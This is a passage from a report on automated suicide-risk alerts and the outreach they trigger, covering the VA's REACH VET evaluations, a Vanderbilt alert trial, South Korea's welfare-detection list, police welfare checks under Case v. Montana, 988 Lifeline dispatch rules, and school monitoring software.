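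Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Releasing training data could expose patients or texters, and publishing the criteria for alerts could help someone planning an attack avoid detection. These reasons apply much less to error rates. Knowing that clinicians had confirmed 12 percent of a system's alerts would not help anyone evade it or expose anyone's messages. A school or hospital can demand error rates before it signs a contract and can test the software on cases it has invented, whatever legal right to an explanation a flagged person may have.

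### What to put on the reviewer's screen

A reviewer needs to see the flagged message within the conversation, with earlier messages easy to open. Palod and colleagues cite *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) as finding that people relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources. The screen should also show any evidence against the alert. The experiment with arguments for and against somewhat supports this, though software may miss the most important evidence on either side.

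The error rate should come from similar cases. If about a quarter of alerts involved messages that name a method, an average of 12 percent could combine a rate of 40 percent for those alerts with 3 percent for the rest. The service should also show how many cases the rate is based on. If clinicians confirmed 12 of 100 similar alerts, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 20 percent. A service that has checked only ten such alerts should say that it doesn't yet know the rate.

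The screen should also list the data the software did not have. For a health-record alert, it might show that the latest data are three weeks old and include nothing from other hospitals. For a chat alert, it might show that the software read only the last 20 messages and had no access to the user's earlier conversations. The reviewer could then open the older messages, or ask a clinician to call the patient, before treating a gap in the data as a sign of safety or danger.

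## When the alert leads to clinical or social outreach

A hospital that flags one of its patients can ask a clinician who already treats the patient to get in touch. The patient can decline any help offered, and a false alert may lead to nothing worse than an awkward phone call. The most prominent programme of this kind is REACH VET, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs for patients of its health service.

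### How REACH VET works

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, describe a monthly cycle:

1. Software scores everyone who has had VA hospital or outpatient care in the past two years. It uses diagnoses, prescriptions, visits, past suicide attempts and demographic details.
2. At each of 141 facilities, it lists the patients whose scores are in the top 0.1 percent.
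3. A coordinator at the facility sees the list on a dashboard and informs each patient's clinician.
4. The clinician reviews the patient's treatment and considers what else they need.
5. The clinician contacts the patient, and they decide together what to change. They might write a safety plan for a future crisis, speak more often or sort out whatever has kept the patient from appointments.
6. Staff record each step in a standard note.

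The original REACH VET model was a logistic regression with 61 predictors, according to a presentation by McCarthy. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* reports that it estimated suicide risk over the next 30 days and flagged about 6,800 patients a month in 2021. That is about 48 patients per facility each month.

Because the threshold is a rank and not a probability, each facility knows roughly how much work to expect. But the same score could put a patient on the list at one facility and not at another, and the list doesn't grow in a month when more patients are in danger.

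In the programme's first month of full operation, staff failed to complete many of the steps. The table gives the share of flagged patients for whom staff completed each step.

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the alert | 87% | 98% |
| Clinician acknowledged it | 51% | 91% |
| Clinician reviewed the patient's care | 46% | 88% |
| Someone tried to contact the patient | 43% | 86% |
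| Someone reached the patient | 32% | 61% |

Even at the end of 2018, staff did not reach nearly four in ten of the patients on the list.

### Whether the outreach helped

Patients tend to enter the top 0.1 percent at a bad time, such as after a suicide attempt or a hospital admission, and many would improve without any extra help. Comparing patients before and after the alert would therefore make almost any programme look effective.

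McCarthy and colleagues dealt with this by running the model on records from 2014 and 2015 to find the patients it would have flagged before the programme existed. They also followed patients just below the cut-off in both periods, in case care had changed for everyone. For each group, they compared the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt in the six months before and the six months after the score date.

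| Period | Change in top 0.1% | Change in next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15, before the programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| 2017–18, during the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

Attempts fell among the highest-risk patients in both periods, but they fell by 2 percentage points more under the programme, after subtracting the change in the lower-risk group. Adjusting for age and sex raised this estimate to 5 points (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 6). An increase this large is surprising because the groups differed little in age or sex, so the 2-point figure may be safer to quote.

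The programme was also associated with slightly better attendance. Flagged patients completed about 0.3 more outpatient appointments each over six months, and the share they missed fell by 1 percentage point. They had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and more of them received a new safety plan. The number of outpatient mental health visits did not clearly change.

These results are encouraging, but the study was not a randomised trial. For every outcome except the appointment measures, the groups' trends already differed slightly before the alerts began. Another VA suicide prevention effort could also have helped the highest-risk patients most during the same years. But clinicians who watch patients more closely may learn of more suicide attempts, in which case the true benefit would be larger than the recorded one.

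McCarthy and colleagues found no effect on deaths. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged patients (0.28 percent) died by suicide under the programme, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25 percent) in the earlier period. The study was far too small to settle the question. The researchers calculated that they would need about 430,000 observations to detect a 10 percent fall in suicides.

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, added patients flagged up to June 2021 and followed deaths for up to two years. They again found no association between the programme and deaths from suicide or all causes. The estimate for suicide at two years was 8 percent lower under the programme, but the confidence interval ran from 32 percent lower to 24 percent higher.

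If the fall in attempts is real, one possible reason deaths did not fall is that people who die by suicide differ from those who survive an attempt. Dent and colleagues note that those who die tend to be older, are more often men and use more lethal methods. The outreach may work less well for them. It also can't do much to reduce the total number of veterans' suicides, because the model had not flagged 98.1 percent of the VA patients who died, according to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*.

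### The 2025 revision

In March 2024, the nonprofit Disabled American Veterans warned that the VA's suicide risk model used retired servicemen as its baseline and left out military sexual trauma (Government Executive, *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*, 2024). The Fuller Project, a news organisation, found that the model counted being a white man as a stronger sign of risk than some other factors (Government Executive, 2025). The suicide rate among women veterans rose 24 percent between 2020 and 2021, nearly four times the increase among men.

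These choices matter more when a list has a fixed length. If a man gains points for being white, he can take the place of a woman whose history of sexual assault adds none to her score. Women made up 7 percent of the patients flagged in 2017 and 2018. Men die by suicide more often, so that share does not prove that the model missed women at risk. To find out, a service would need to compare the model's sensitivity for women and men.

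The VA launched REACH VET 2.0 in 2025. The model includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors and leaves out race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Its developers used 650 predictors and data on more than 7 million veterans, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*.

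The revision addresses the critics' specific complaints, but it may not remove the unequal treatment behind them. The new trauma variable doesn't help a woman who has never told a VA clinician what happened to her. Dropping race doesn't guarantee that the model works equally well for every group, because some other predictors, such as those describing the area where a patient lives, may be related to race. Both evaluations of attempts and deaths cover only patients the old model flagged.

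### Interrupting the clinician at Vanderbilt

REACH VET sends a list between appointments. A hospital can also show the alert while the patient is there, so the clinician can ask about suicide in person.

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of alerting clinicians to a patient's suicide risk. The study took place at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, in neurology clinics that did not routinely ask every patient about suicide. When a patient checked in, software estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If it was at least 2 percent, the software randomly assigned the visit to one of two alerts. One was a window that opened on the clinician's screen and stayed there until the clinician dismissed it. The other was a line in the patient's summary panel reading "elevated suicide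 risk score", which showed the same information as the window if the clinician moved the cursor over it.

Over six months, the software flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, or 8 percent.

| Result | Interrupting alert (289 visits) | Passive alert (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The 42 percent figure counts clinicians who clicked to say they would assess the patient. Only about half of those visits have an assessment in the notes, which lowers the figure to 22 percent. Some clinicians may have assessed the patient without recording it, while others may have clicked just to close the window. The 22 percent figure is more cautious but still far above the passive alert's 4 percent.

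A year earlier, clinicians in the same clinics had recorded assessments at 8 percent of visits by patients with similar scores. The passive alert does not seem to have raised that rate. The on-screen alerts in Copenhagen had no clear effect either, but the dispatchers there were already listening for cardiac arrests. Neurologists seldom ask about suicide, so a reminder had much more potential to change what they did.

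The trial can't show how long the effect would last. The 71 clinicians each saw an average of about four interrupting alerts in six months, which is probably too few to cause alert fatigue. A hospital that used the same window in every department might get a weaker response.

The trial also could not show whether asking prevented harm. It was too small to measure an effect on attempts or deaths, and the hospital's records showed no suicidal thoughts, attempts or psychiatric admissions in either group within 30 days. The model's scores implied that about 19 of the 561 patients would attempt suicide in that time. Some may have attempted suicide and gone to another hospital, but a gap this large suggests that the model overestimated the risk in these clinics.

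Walsh and colleagues call for a larger trial that compares alerts with ordinary care. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a randomised evaluation of a risk model among behavioural health patients in three large American health systems. Under the usual procedure in these systems, a clinician may stop asking about suicidal thoughts if a patient denies having them or skips that item on the questionnaire. A risk score could give the clinician a reason to keep asking.

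### South Korea's household list

South Korea uses a similar approach outside medicine. In 2014 a woman and her two adult daughters killed themselves in Seoul, leaving a note of apology and money for overdue bills (The Korea Times, 2023). The following year the government introduced software to find households in hardship that had not applied for help. It screens for poverty, illness and debt, not suicidal thoughts.

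*The Current Status and Implications of Artificial Intelligence Applications in South Korea's Social Security Sector* (Kim, 2025) describes how South Korea uses automated alerts to direct welfare outreach. Public and private bodies send records of problems such as power cuts, water cuts and unpaid health insurance to the government. In one round in 2024, these records covered about 9.5 million people, and a machine-learning model selected about 150,000 of them. Local welfare officials then phone or visit the selected people in their area, tell them what help they could get and help them apply. The officials record the results, which developers use to refine the model.

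| Year | People flagged | People who received support | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 114,609 | 18,318 | 16.0% |
| 2019 | 633,075 | 228,009 | 36.0% |
| 2021 | 1,339,909 | 663,874 | 49.5% |
| 2023 | 1,388,689 | 686,439 | 49.4% |
| 2025 | 1.37 million | 880,000 | 63.9% |

The 2025 figures, from Park's *Number of People Identified and Supported in Welfare Blind Spots Increases 44-Fold* (2026), show that the list leads officials to many people who accept some kind of help. But "support" covers anything from a state benefit to a charity's food parcel. In 2023, about four in five of those supported received private help, and fewer than 2 percent of those flagged received the main state benefit for people in poverty. Many were struggling but did not meet its strict conditions. None of these figures shows whether the visits reduced suicides.

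Several deaths show where the process can fail. A mother and two daughters who died in Suwon in August 2022 had serious illnesses and could not always pay their rent. The software had data only on their unpaid health insurance and left them off the list, according to Asia Economy's *Neglected Vulnerable Groups... The 'Welfare Gap' Exposed by the 'Suwon Three Mothers'*. Officials tried to visit them about the unpaid premiums, but the family had moved without registering the new address, apparently to avoid debt collectors. The government responded by collecting more kinds of data and using phone numbers to trace people.

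The woman whose death The Korea Times discusses was already on the list, so more data would not have helped her. An official had written, phoned and gone to her building in July 2023, but the address was not detailed enough for him to find her home. He had 550 households to check in two months. Asia Economy's *Suspected Financial Hardship* reports that a mother and her adult child died in Daejeon in 2025 after receiving three emergency payments. They had been found, but the money was not enough to keep them safe, or was not what they most needed.

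When officials cannot find someone, they may close the case as a "non-target". In South Jeolla province, such closures rose from 2,681 in 2018 to 11,514 in 2021, according to Asia Economy's *Jeon Nam-do Councilor Choi Seon-guk Points Out 'Inadequate Management'*. If developers treat these closures as evidence that the households did not need help, the model could learn to overlook people who are hard to reach.

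### Why a wrong alert does less harm here

If the VA had sent police to everyone on its list, officers would have visited about 360 people for each one who died by suicide within six months. It can still be reasonable to phone everyone on the list, because the suicide rate among flagged patients within those six months was four times the 0.07 percent at which Ross and colleagues found follow-up calls worth their cost. This comparison assumes the calls work as well as Ross and colleagues supposed. The VA's studies of deaths have neither confirmed that nor ruled it out.

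A clinician can also correct a wrong score before anyone is upset. Suppose a patient's score has risen because she went to the emergency department twice and started a new drug. Her doctor may know that both visits were for migraine and that the drug is helping. A call to the patient then adds evidence that wasn't available to the doctor or the software. She can explain what is going on or say she would rather not talk about it.

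People in real danger can also refuse help. A mother and daughter found dead in Suwon in April 2025 had declined to apply for livelihood support, although the ministry had referred them to the city for help nine months earlier, according to Asia Economy. Officials who accept refusals will lose some people this way, but persisting may frighten others away from asking for help.

Outreach can also be coercive, depending on the rules that govern it. A patient who tells a caller that she plans to kill herself tonight may set off an emergency response and could be held involuntarily. A patient who depends on a hospital for treatment may not feel free to refuse its calls.

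### The limits of outreach

Software can lengthen an outreach list much faster than a service can hire staff to work through it. If the VA flagged the top 1 percent of patients instead of the top 0.1 percent, each facility would have about 480 cases a month. In South Korea, the number of dedicated welfare officials rose by 24 percent between 2019 and 2021, while the number of households on their lists more than doubled, according to Asia Economy.

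Asia Economy's *Field Officials Overburdened in 'Crisis Household Detection' to Prevent Welfare Blind Spots* reports an average of 95 households per official in 2022, and 218 on Jeju. One official in Seoul said she and her colleagues often couldn't meet people during working hours because many were day labourers and away from home. The data can also be two months old when an official receives a name. Kim found no evidence that the software had reduced routine work or improved services, and reports that officials generally see new technology as a source of extra tasks.

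People can seldom opt out of being scored, even though they can decline the help that follows. Vanderbilt's ethics board let the researchers run their trial without patients' consent, because asking for it might have led clinicians to discuss suicide and so changed the result. That is a good reason to go without consent in a short trial, but it doesn't justify doing so in a permanent service. In South Korea, a law authorises the data collection, yet officials report that some people are upset to be contacted and ask how the government knew about their problems. A service could tell people in advance that it uses their records to score them and let them opt out, though some of those at greatest risk might opt out too.

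An alert can also harm someone after everyone has agreed it was wrong. At Vanderbilt, closing the alert window did not remove the label from the patient's summary panel. A doctor who later saw "elevated suicide risk score" might take the patient's complaint of pain less seriously, or hesitate to prescribe a drug the patient needs. Hospitals could reduce this harm by removing old scores and recording what the clinician concluded. The problem is more public in South Korea, where officials sometimes leave a notice at the home of someone they can't find, and many people do not want their neighbours to see it.

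Finally, a health service can score only its own patients. In 2021, 6,392 American veterans died by suicide, and 62 percent were not using VA health care. REACH VET could not have flagged most of those veterans, however accurate its model, and they had no VA clinician to call them.

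## When the alert leads to a police visit

Chat companies, schools and crisis lines rarely have staff who can go to someone's home at night. If they think a person may die before a clinician or relative can help, they usually ask the police to visit. The officers have not read the conversation, so they depend on what other people tell them about the person and the address.

### Finding the right police force and address

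A school has a home address for each pupil, though it may be out of date or belong to the other parent. A chat company may have only an email address and a location estimated from the user's internet connection. The former dispatcher who wrote for Police1 points out that this estimate is unreliable if the user is on hotel Wi-Fi, has borrowed a device or uses a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from.

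The company also has to find the right police force. Some reports go through a central body first, as Meta's do in Uttar Pradesh and OpenAI's did in the Brazilian farmer's case. In the United States, each 911 centre covers its own area, so a company needs a fairly accurate location to know which one to call.

Crisis lines can have similar trouble even though people contact them directly. The 988 Lifeline, the US national crisis line, is a network of more than 200 independent centres that answer calls, texts and online chats. According to GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the network generally routes calls by the caller's approximate location, texts by the phone number's area code, and chats by the zip code the person types in. A student in Texas who still has an Ohio phone number may therefore reach a counsellor in Ohio when texting.

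If a counsellor decides that someone needs an emergency response, 988 can't transfer the call to 911. According to guidance for 911 staff from Naylor Network, the counsellor has to relay the information to the dispatcher instead.

Responders sometimes can't find the person. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal*, collected figures from centres in the 988 network and its predecessor. In the two largest datasets, which cover 58,216 emergency dispatches between 2019 and 2023, responders could not locate the person in about 7,600 cases, or 13 percent. Some of these people may have left before help arrived. But a counsellor can ask a caller for an address, so a company that has to estimate one may well find a smaller share of people.

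When the address is wrong, the person in danger gets no help, and officers may wake a stranger they expect to be suicidal and possibly armed. If the home at an old address is empty, officers may mistake the silence for a sign that someone inside is hurt.

### What the officers are told

The table follows the invented woman who posted at 2:10 a.m. that she did not want to be here tomorrow.

| Who passes it on | What they know | What they tell the next person |
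|---|---|---|
| Software | One sentence scored 0.83 for suicidal language | "High risk" |
| Company reviewer | One post, two replies, no history | "She says she will end her life tonight", with a phone number and approximate location |
| Dispatcher | What the reviewer said, and an address worked out from the phone number | "Welfare check on a suicidal female", with a street address |

A doubtful score can reach the officers as a fact even if everyone in the chain is honest. The reviewer thinks the danger is probably immediate but leaves out "probably" because the decision to call has already been made on that basis. The dispatcher shortens the report because officers need to leave quickly. When they knock, they don't know that the woman might have been quoting a song or that the address was partly a guess.

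Real dispatches can be just as short. In *Case v. Montana* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026), three officers went to do "a welfare check on a suicidal male". They had far better evidence than the officers in the example, because the woman who called 911 met them outside the house and told them what she had heard. With a machine alert, there may be nobody at the scene who has read the messages.

A company could preserve more of the evidence by sending the dispatcher the exact words and time of the message, an explanation of how it found the address, and a phone number for the reviewer. The Police1 article suggests sending AI alerts to the 911 centre as a standard electronic message, with required fields for the source, time, location, confidence score and contact details. A supervisor would then decide whether to send anyone.

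The confidence score could mislead the supervisor, because when few users are at risk it may be far higher than the real probability that the alert is true. It would be more useful to give the share of similar past alerts that proved true and explain what the company counted as "true". The message would also need to include a way to withdraw the alert. The security staff in Baltimore County had no way to withdraw theirs once the principal had passed it on.

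The Police1 writer opposes letting a chatbot call 911 by itself, partly because of swatting, in which someone makes a hoax report to send armed police to another person's home. If calls were automatic, a hoaxer would only need to type a suicide note into the victim's account.

### When US police may enter without a warrant

American officers can knock on a door and talk to whoever answers. They normally need a warrant to go inside without permission, because the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court has ruled on two welfare checks that tested the emergency exception to the warrant requirement.

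In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), a woman reported that her husband, Edward Caniglia, was suicidal. He spoke to the police on his porch and agreed to go to a hospital for psychiatric testing. After he left, officers went inside and took his two handguns. Lower courts approved this as part of the police's "community caretaking" role. The Supreme Court refused to recognise a broad power to enter homes based on that role, though it accepted that officers may go in to help someone who is injured or in imminent danger of injury.

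*Case v. Montana* concerned a man who did appear to be in such danger. William Case told his former girlfriend on the phone that he was going to kill himself. She heard a click like the cocking of a gun, then a pop, then nothing. The responding officers knew that he had threatened suicide before and had once seemed to try to provoke the police into shooting him. They knocked and shouted but got no reply. Through the windows they saw an empty holster and a notepad they took to be a suicide note.

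The police went in about 40 minutes after arriving, with long-barrelled guns and a shield. Case was hiding in a bedroom closet. When he threw open the curtain with a dark object in his hand, an officer took it for a gun and shot him in the abdomen. Case recovered, and a jury convicted him of assaulting an officer. He appealed, arguing that the police had entered unlawfully.

On 14 January 2026, the Court unanimously held that an officer may enter a home without a warrant if the officer has "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside has a serious injury or is in imminent danger of one. The Court took this standard from *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006) and found that the officers had met it. It declined to require probable cause, the standard for criminal searches, as some federal appeals courts had done in emergencies. It also rejected the Montana court's test, which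 resembled the weaker "reasonable suspicion" that lets police stop someone briefly in the street. Once inside, officers may search only as far as is reasonably necessary to deal with the emergency and stay safe.

Case had argued that the main danger came from the entry itself, since he had threatened to shoot any officers who came. The Court replied that he might already have been bleeding inside the house, or about to kill himself. He had not challenged how the officers behaved once inside, so the Court did not decide whether shooting him was reasonable.

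Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but warned that entering will not always be reasonable when someone is suicidal, because the police can make the situation more dangerous. She cited a case in which officers acting on a neighbour's report kicked and struck a man who had said he was not suicidal and told them to leave. She suggested that officers might first talk to the person by phone or from a distance, ask relatives to help, or call negotiators or mental health professionals.

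### When the only evidence is an alert

None of the opinions discusses software, so it is unsettled whether a machine's alert could justify entry on its own. In Montana, the officers had a witness who had just spoken to Case, their own knowledge of him, and what they saw through the windows. The Court considered all of this together and did not say how much would have been enough or how likely an injury must seem to an officer.

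A court would have to decide how much weight to give an alert from a company that may not have published its error rate. The legal test is whether the person is seriously hurt or about to be. Even a correct alert might not meet it, because very few users who express a plan die by suicide that week.

Officers don't need certainty, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds Warrantless Entry in Emergency Aid Case* notes that the Court had earlier said officers do not need "ironclad proof" of a serious injury. Suppose a user writes that she took an overdose ten minutes ago, the company has a confirmed address, and officers can hear her phone ringing unanswered inside. A court might well find that enough to justify entry. It should be much more doubtful if officers have only a high score for despairing language, an estimated address and silence at three in the morning,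 when most people are asleep.

It is also unclear what officers may do if the person answers and tells them to leave. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing only for himself, traced the emergency exception to an old common-law rule that lets anyone enter a property to prevent serious harm. In the version he quotes, the rule does not apply if the rescuer knows that the person doesn't want help. The Court did not adopt that limit, which would have barred police from entering to save many of the people who most clearly intend to die.

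### Injuries and deaths

The best available American figures on harm are in Sotomayor's opinion, which cites a Washington Post investigation. It counted 178 cases over two years in which officers shot and killed the person they had been called to help, or about one death every four days. The risk per visit can't be calculated from the opinion because it doesn't include the number of such calls police answered. If they answered 100,000 a year, about 1 in 1,100 would have ended in such a death. At two million a year, the rate would be about 1 in 22,000.

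She also cites research that people with serious mental health conditions are seven times as likely as the general population to be killed during police interactions. This may be partly because the police meet them more often. Another study found that police shootings involving suicidal behaviour, substance use or serious mental illness were 2.1 times as likely to be fatal as other police shootings. That study compares only shootings, so it cannot show how often a visit leads to one.

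Most visits probably end without violence. *Who you gonna call*, a study of Australian police reports about people with psychosis, found no violence in most encounters. But a visit can do harm even if nobody is physically hurt. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that police presence alone can frighten a person in crisis, and that bringing a mental health worker does not remove the danger while officers control the scene and may use force.

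These figures don't distinguish visits that began with a machine alert from other visits, so the rate of injury or death for alert-driven visits is unknown. Individual cases show that visits can start in different ways.

| Case | What prompted the visit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Caniglia v. Strom* | His wife's report | Police took his guns after he left for hospital |
| *Case v. Montana* | His former girlfriend's 911 call | An officer shot him, and he recovered |
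| Kenwood High School, Maryland | An alert from camera software | Officers drew guns and handcuffed a pupil with a crisp packet |
| Bonita Springs, Florida | An alert from Anthropic's software | Deputies detained the woman without incident |
| Meerut, India | Meta's alert, though possibly after a user's report | Officers took a man in critical condition to hospital |

Software clearly prompted the visits in Maryland and Florida. Neither visit ended in a shooting, but two cases are far too few to estimate the risk of one, and both concerned threats to others.

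### The 988 Lifeline's rules on dispatch without consent

Crisis lines have had longer than chatbot companies to work out when to call the police. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) sets out what its centres must do:

1. The counsellor asks everyone about recent suicidal thoughts and whether they have hurt themselves that day.
2. If the danger is imminent, the counsellor tries to get the person to take part in a plan for their own safety, using the least invasive help that will work.
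3. The counsellor sends emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when the person can't or won't act to stay safe or has already begun an attempt.
4. The centre confirms that responders reached the person, or records its efforts to find out.
5. A supervisor reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours.

A supervisor must also be available at all hours, and the policy recommends that counsellors get a supervisor's approval before asking for a dispatch. Its companion guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), defines imminent risk as a situation in which, without action, the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves "in the very near future", but does not give a number of hours. Drapeau wants a more precise definition because counsellors may judge the same caller differently.

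His data show how often centres in the network called for an emergency response. The first column covers October 2019 to September 2023 for local centres that chose to report. The second covers national backup centres from June 2019.

| | Local centres | National backup centres |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | 1,968,317 | 1,155,584 |
| Help sent with consent | 16,779 (0.9%) | 10,125 (0.9%) |
| Help sent without consent | 16,402 (0.8%) | 7,281 (0.6%) |
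| Help sent, person not found | 5,578 (0.3%) | 2,051 (0.2%) |
| All dispatches | 38,759 (2.0%) | 19,457 (1.7%) |

Counsellors therefore sent help without consent on roughly 1 call in 130. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) counts more than 15 million calls since the 988 number launched in July 2022. At the same rates, counsellors would have sent help about 280,000 times, including about 110,000 times without consent. These figures include ambulances and fire crews, so they overstate the number of police visits. They also come from centres that kept records differently, and many local centres stopped reporting.

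988 Lifeline tells the public in *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters* that more than half of its dispatches have the caller's consent. Drapeau's totals support this only if cases in which nobody found the person are excluded. When those cases are included, 46 percent of dispatches were recorded as having consent.

Centres have differed widely in how often they send emergency services. In a sample of calls from 2007, one centre sent them for 0.5 percent of its calls and another for 8.5 percent. Differences in callers' needs may explain part of the gap, but it is so large that the centres' own habits probably mattered too.

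Counsellors can also intervene too little. Drapeau describes a study of earlier crisis lines in which researchers listened to 33 calls where a suicide attempt was under way. Counsellors sent emergency services in only six. Eight of the callers changed their minds, but in ten calls the counsellor did not try to start a rescue. The Lifeline wrote its first rules on imminent risk partly in response.

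In a statement on police involvement, 988 Lifeline (2024) acknowledges that it is questionable how effective police are at preventing suicide. It still allows dispatch without consent because suicidal people are usually ambivalent about dying, and their distress can affect their judgement. This policy may keep some people from ever calling. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41 percent worried that using 988 would bring the police.

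### A counsellor between the software and the dispatcher

A Police1 article proposes putting a crisis counsellor between the chatbot and the emergency call centre. When the software detects clear signs of danger, it would offer to connect the user to a counsellor by phone or text. The counsellor would receive a short machine-written summary, along with any address or emergency contacts the user had agreed to share. After talking to the user, the counsellor could continue the conversation, bring in a mobile crisis team or call 911.

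Having a counsellor talk to the user before police are sent would fix much of what goes wrong in the hand-off. The counsellor could ask whether the message was a joke and where the user was, and the dispatcher would hear from someone who had spoken to them. A conversation also often makes a visit unnecessary. Between April and September 2021, 163 centres recorded 46,116 calls in which the risk fell enough that nobody needed to send help, about five such calls for every dispatch.

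However, those callers had chosen to ring a crisis line, while a chatbot user might refuse the offer or close the app. The counsellor would then be handling the equivalent of a third-party report. Under the 988 rules, counsellors should gather whatever the person reporting knows and try to reach the person at risk directly. In the 2021 data, counsellors handling such reports sent help without consent 1,316 times and with consent 744 times, whereas for calls in general the two were about equal. So the proposal would probably work best for users who agree to talk, and counsellors would still face hard decisions about the others.

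It would also need more counsellors. In the worked example, 1,714 alerts per million users remain after review each week. A service with ten million American users would send 17,140 people a week to counsellors if everyone accepted. Based on GAO's figures, 988 received about 157,000 calls, texts and chats a week in September 2025, so this one service would add 11 percent.

The summary also creates a risk, because a counsellor might begin the call believing whatever the software included. Showing the user's recent messages next to the summary, with permission, would help.

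### Mobile crisis teams

A mobile crisis team sends a mental health worker, often with a paramedic, instead of the police. In Chapel Hill, North Carolina, the team also has a counsellor in the 911 centre who can help callers by phone while they wait for a visit, or make the visit unnecessary, according to the Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *Orange County CARE Team Pilot Evaluation Report* (2025). Other places, such as San Mateo, California, send a clinician alongside officers.

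The results are promising but limited. In Boulder, Colorado, a clinician and a paramedic made 246 visits in their first full year and resolved most of them without police or a trip to hospital, according to the City of Boulder's *2024-2025 Statistical Report*. *Texas Has the Evidence, Now We Need the Leadership*, from the advocacy group Texas Appleseed, reports that Chicago's teams answered more than 1,500 calls in three years without an arrest, and that force was used in fewer than 0.1 percent of them, which would be one call at most. Arnold Ventures' *Alternative Crisis Response* cites a study in which reports of minor offences fell after Denver introduced a team, but cautions that a rise in serious crime at the time may also have reduced the reports by drawing police away from minor offences.

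These figures can't show that the teams are safer than police for the same callers, because the teams get easier calls. Boulder's took only calls with no sign of violence, weapons or crime. A sample guide for 911 centres described by CrisisTalk sorts calls into four levels and assigns traditional emergency responders to the most urgent, with or without a mobile team. If a company referred only people in imminent danger, its referrals would mostly be in that most urgent group, so the police would often still go. The teams would be more useful if companies could also request a visit for someone in serious distress but not about to die.

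Such a visit also requires an available team. Boulder's team made fewer than five visits a week. Human Rights Watch fears that restructuring of the US health department will weaken programmes that don't involve the police.

### Right Care, Right Person

England and Wales have tried to reduce police visits by changing which requests the police accept. In December 2022, police chiefs there agreed to adopt Right Care, Right Person, a policy under which health and social services should answer most calls about people who need their help. The policy applies to many requests for a welfare check.

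*Right Care, Right Person* (2024), the UK government's evaluation of the policy of that name, analysed data from five police forces. After the policy began, the forces received fewer calls each month about concern for someone's safety and sent officers to fewer of them, which saved police time. However, health and social services often lacked the staff to take over. Control-room workers had to make difficult decisions from incomplete information, and people in all the services worried that nobody would respond to some calls. The evaluation examined how the policy was put into practice, so it can't show whether more people came to harm.

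Coroners have described cases in which nobody able to enter the home went there in time. On 6 January 2025, 24-year-old Sophie Cotton missed an important meeting. According to the coroner's report (Sutton, 2025), at 3:46 p.m. a social worker made the first of four calls asking the police to check on her. The police refused all four requests. A legal summary, *Case ("Right Care Right Person" PFD report). Sophie Cotton (Durham Constabulary)* (2025), adds that they refused even though a relative believed there was a real and immediate risk to her life, and that they referred the family to mental health services, which had no power to enter a locked home. The family forced their way in and found her dead. The inquest concluded that she died by suicide.

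In another coroner's report, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Lesley Higginson*, a care service could not reach a woman it contacted remotely every day. The ambulance service declined to visit, and the local police's policy excluded such checks when health services were better placed to help. Neither this case nor Sophie Cotton's, in which people made the calls, involved software that predicted suicide. But software could easily report a missed daily contact, and the alert would be useless if no service accepted it.

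Deaths like these are strong evidence that the police sometimes refuse to visit when they should. They can't show whether the policy does more harm than good, because coroners don't investigate the needless, frightening visits that the policy prevented. *Should police be turning up at all* (2026), a study of one English force, found that officers still intervened in some cases under the policy.

A stricter rule can also make reports less accurate. Police and fire services told the government's evaluators that ambulance staff seemed to adapt what they said to make sure someone came. When the police phoned the people who needed help, the problem was sometimes less serious than the ambulance service had reported. A company that knew the police would attend only for immediate danger to life would have the same incentive to leave its doubts out of the alert.

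## What false alarms and missed cases cost

American school districts are public bodies, so reporters can request records of the alerts that districts receive. Those records include more about what happens after an alert than chat companies have published, but they rarely show whether the child was in danger.

### How schools monitor pupils

Schools have bought monitoring software partly because they lack the money and staff to deal with suicide risk themselves, according to *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024), a commentary from the American research institute RAND. Gaggle, one of the main vendors, covers about six million pupils in roughly 1,500 districts.

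Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, describe how Gaggle works in Vancouver, Washington. Its software scans what pupils write or search for on school laptops at any hour, and on their own devices while they are logged in to a school account. When it detects possible self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers. They alert the school if they think the problem may be serious, and phone if the danger seems imminent. If nobody answers, which is rare, Gaggle may ask the police for a welfare check.

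In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 school surveillance companies in the first half of 2024. Twelve said they monitored pupils around the clock, wherever they were, but only six mentioned human reviewers. Two, Gaggle and Netsweeper, said they would contact the police after hours if necessary.

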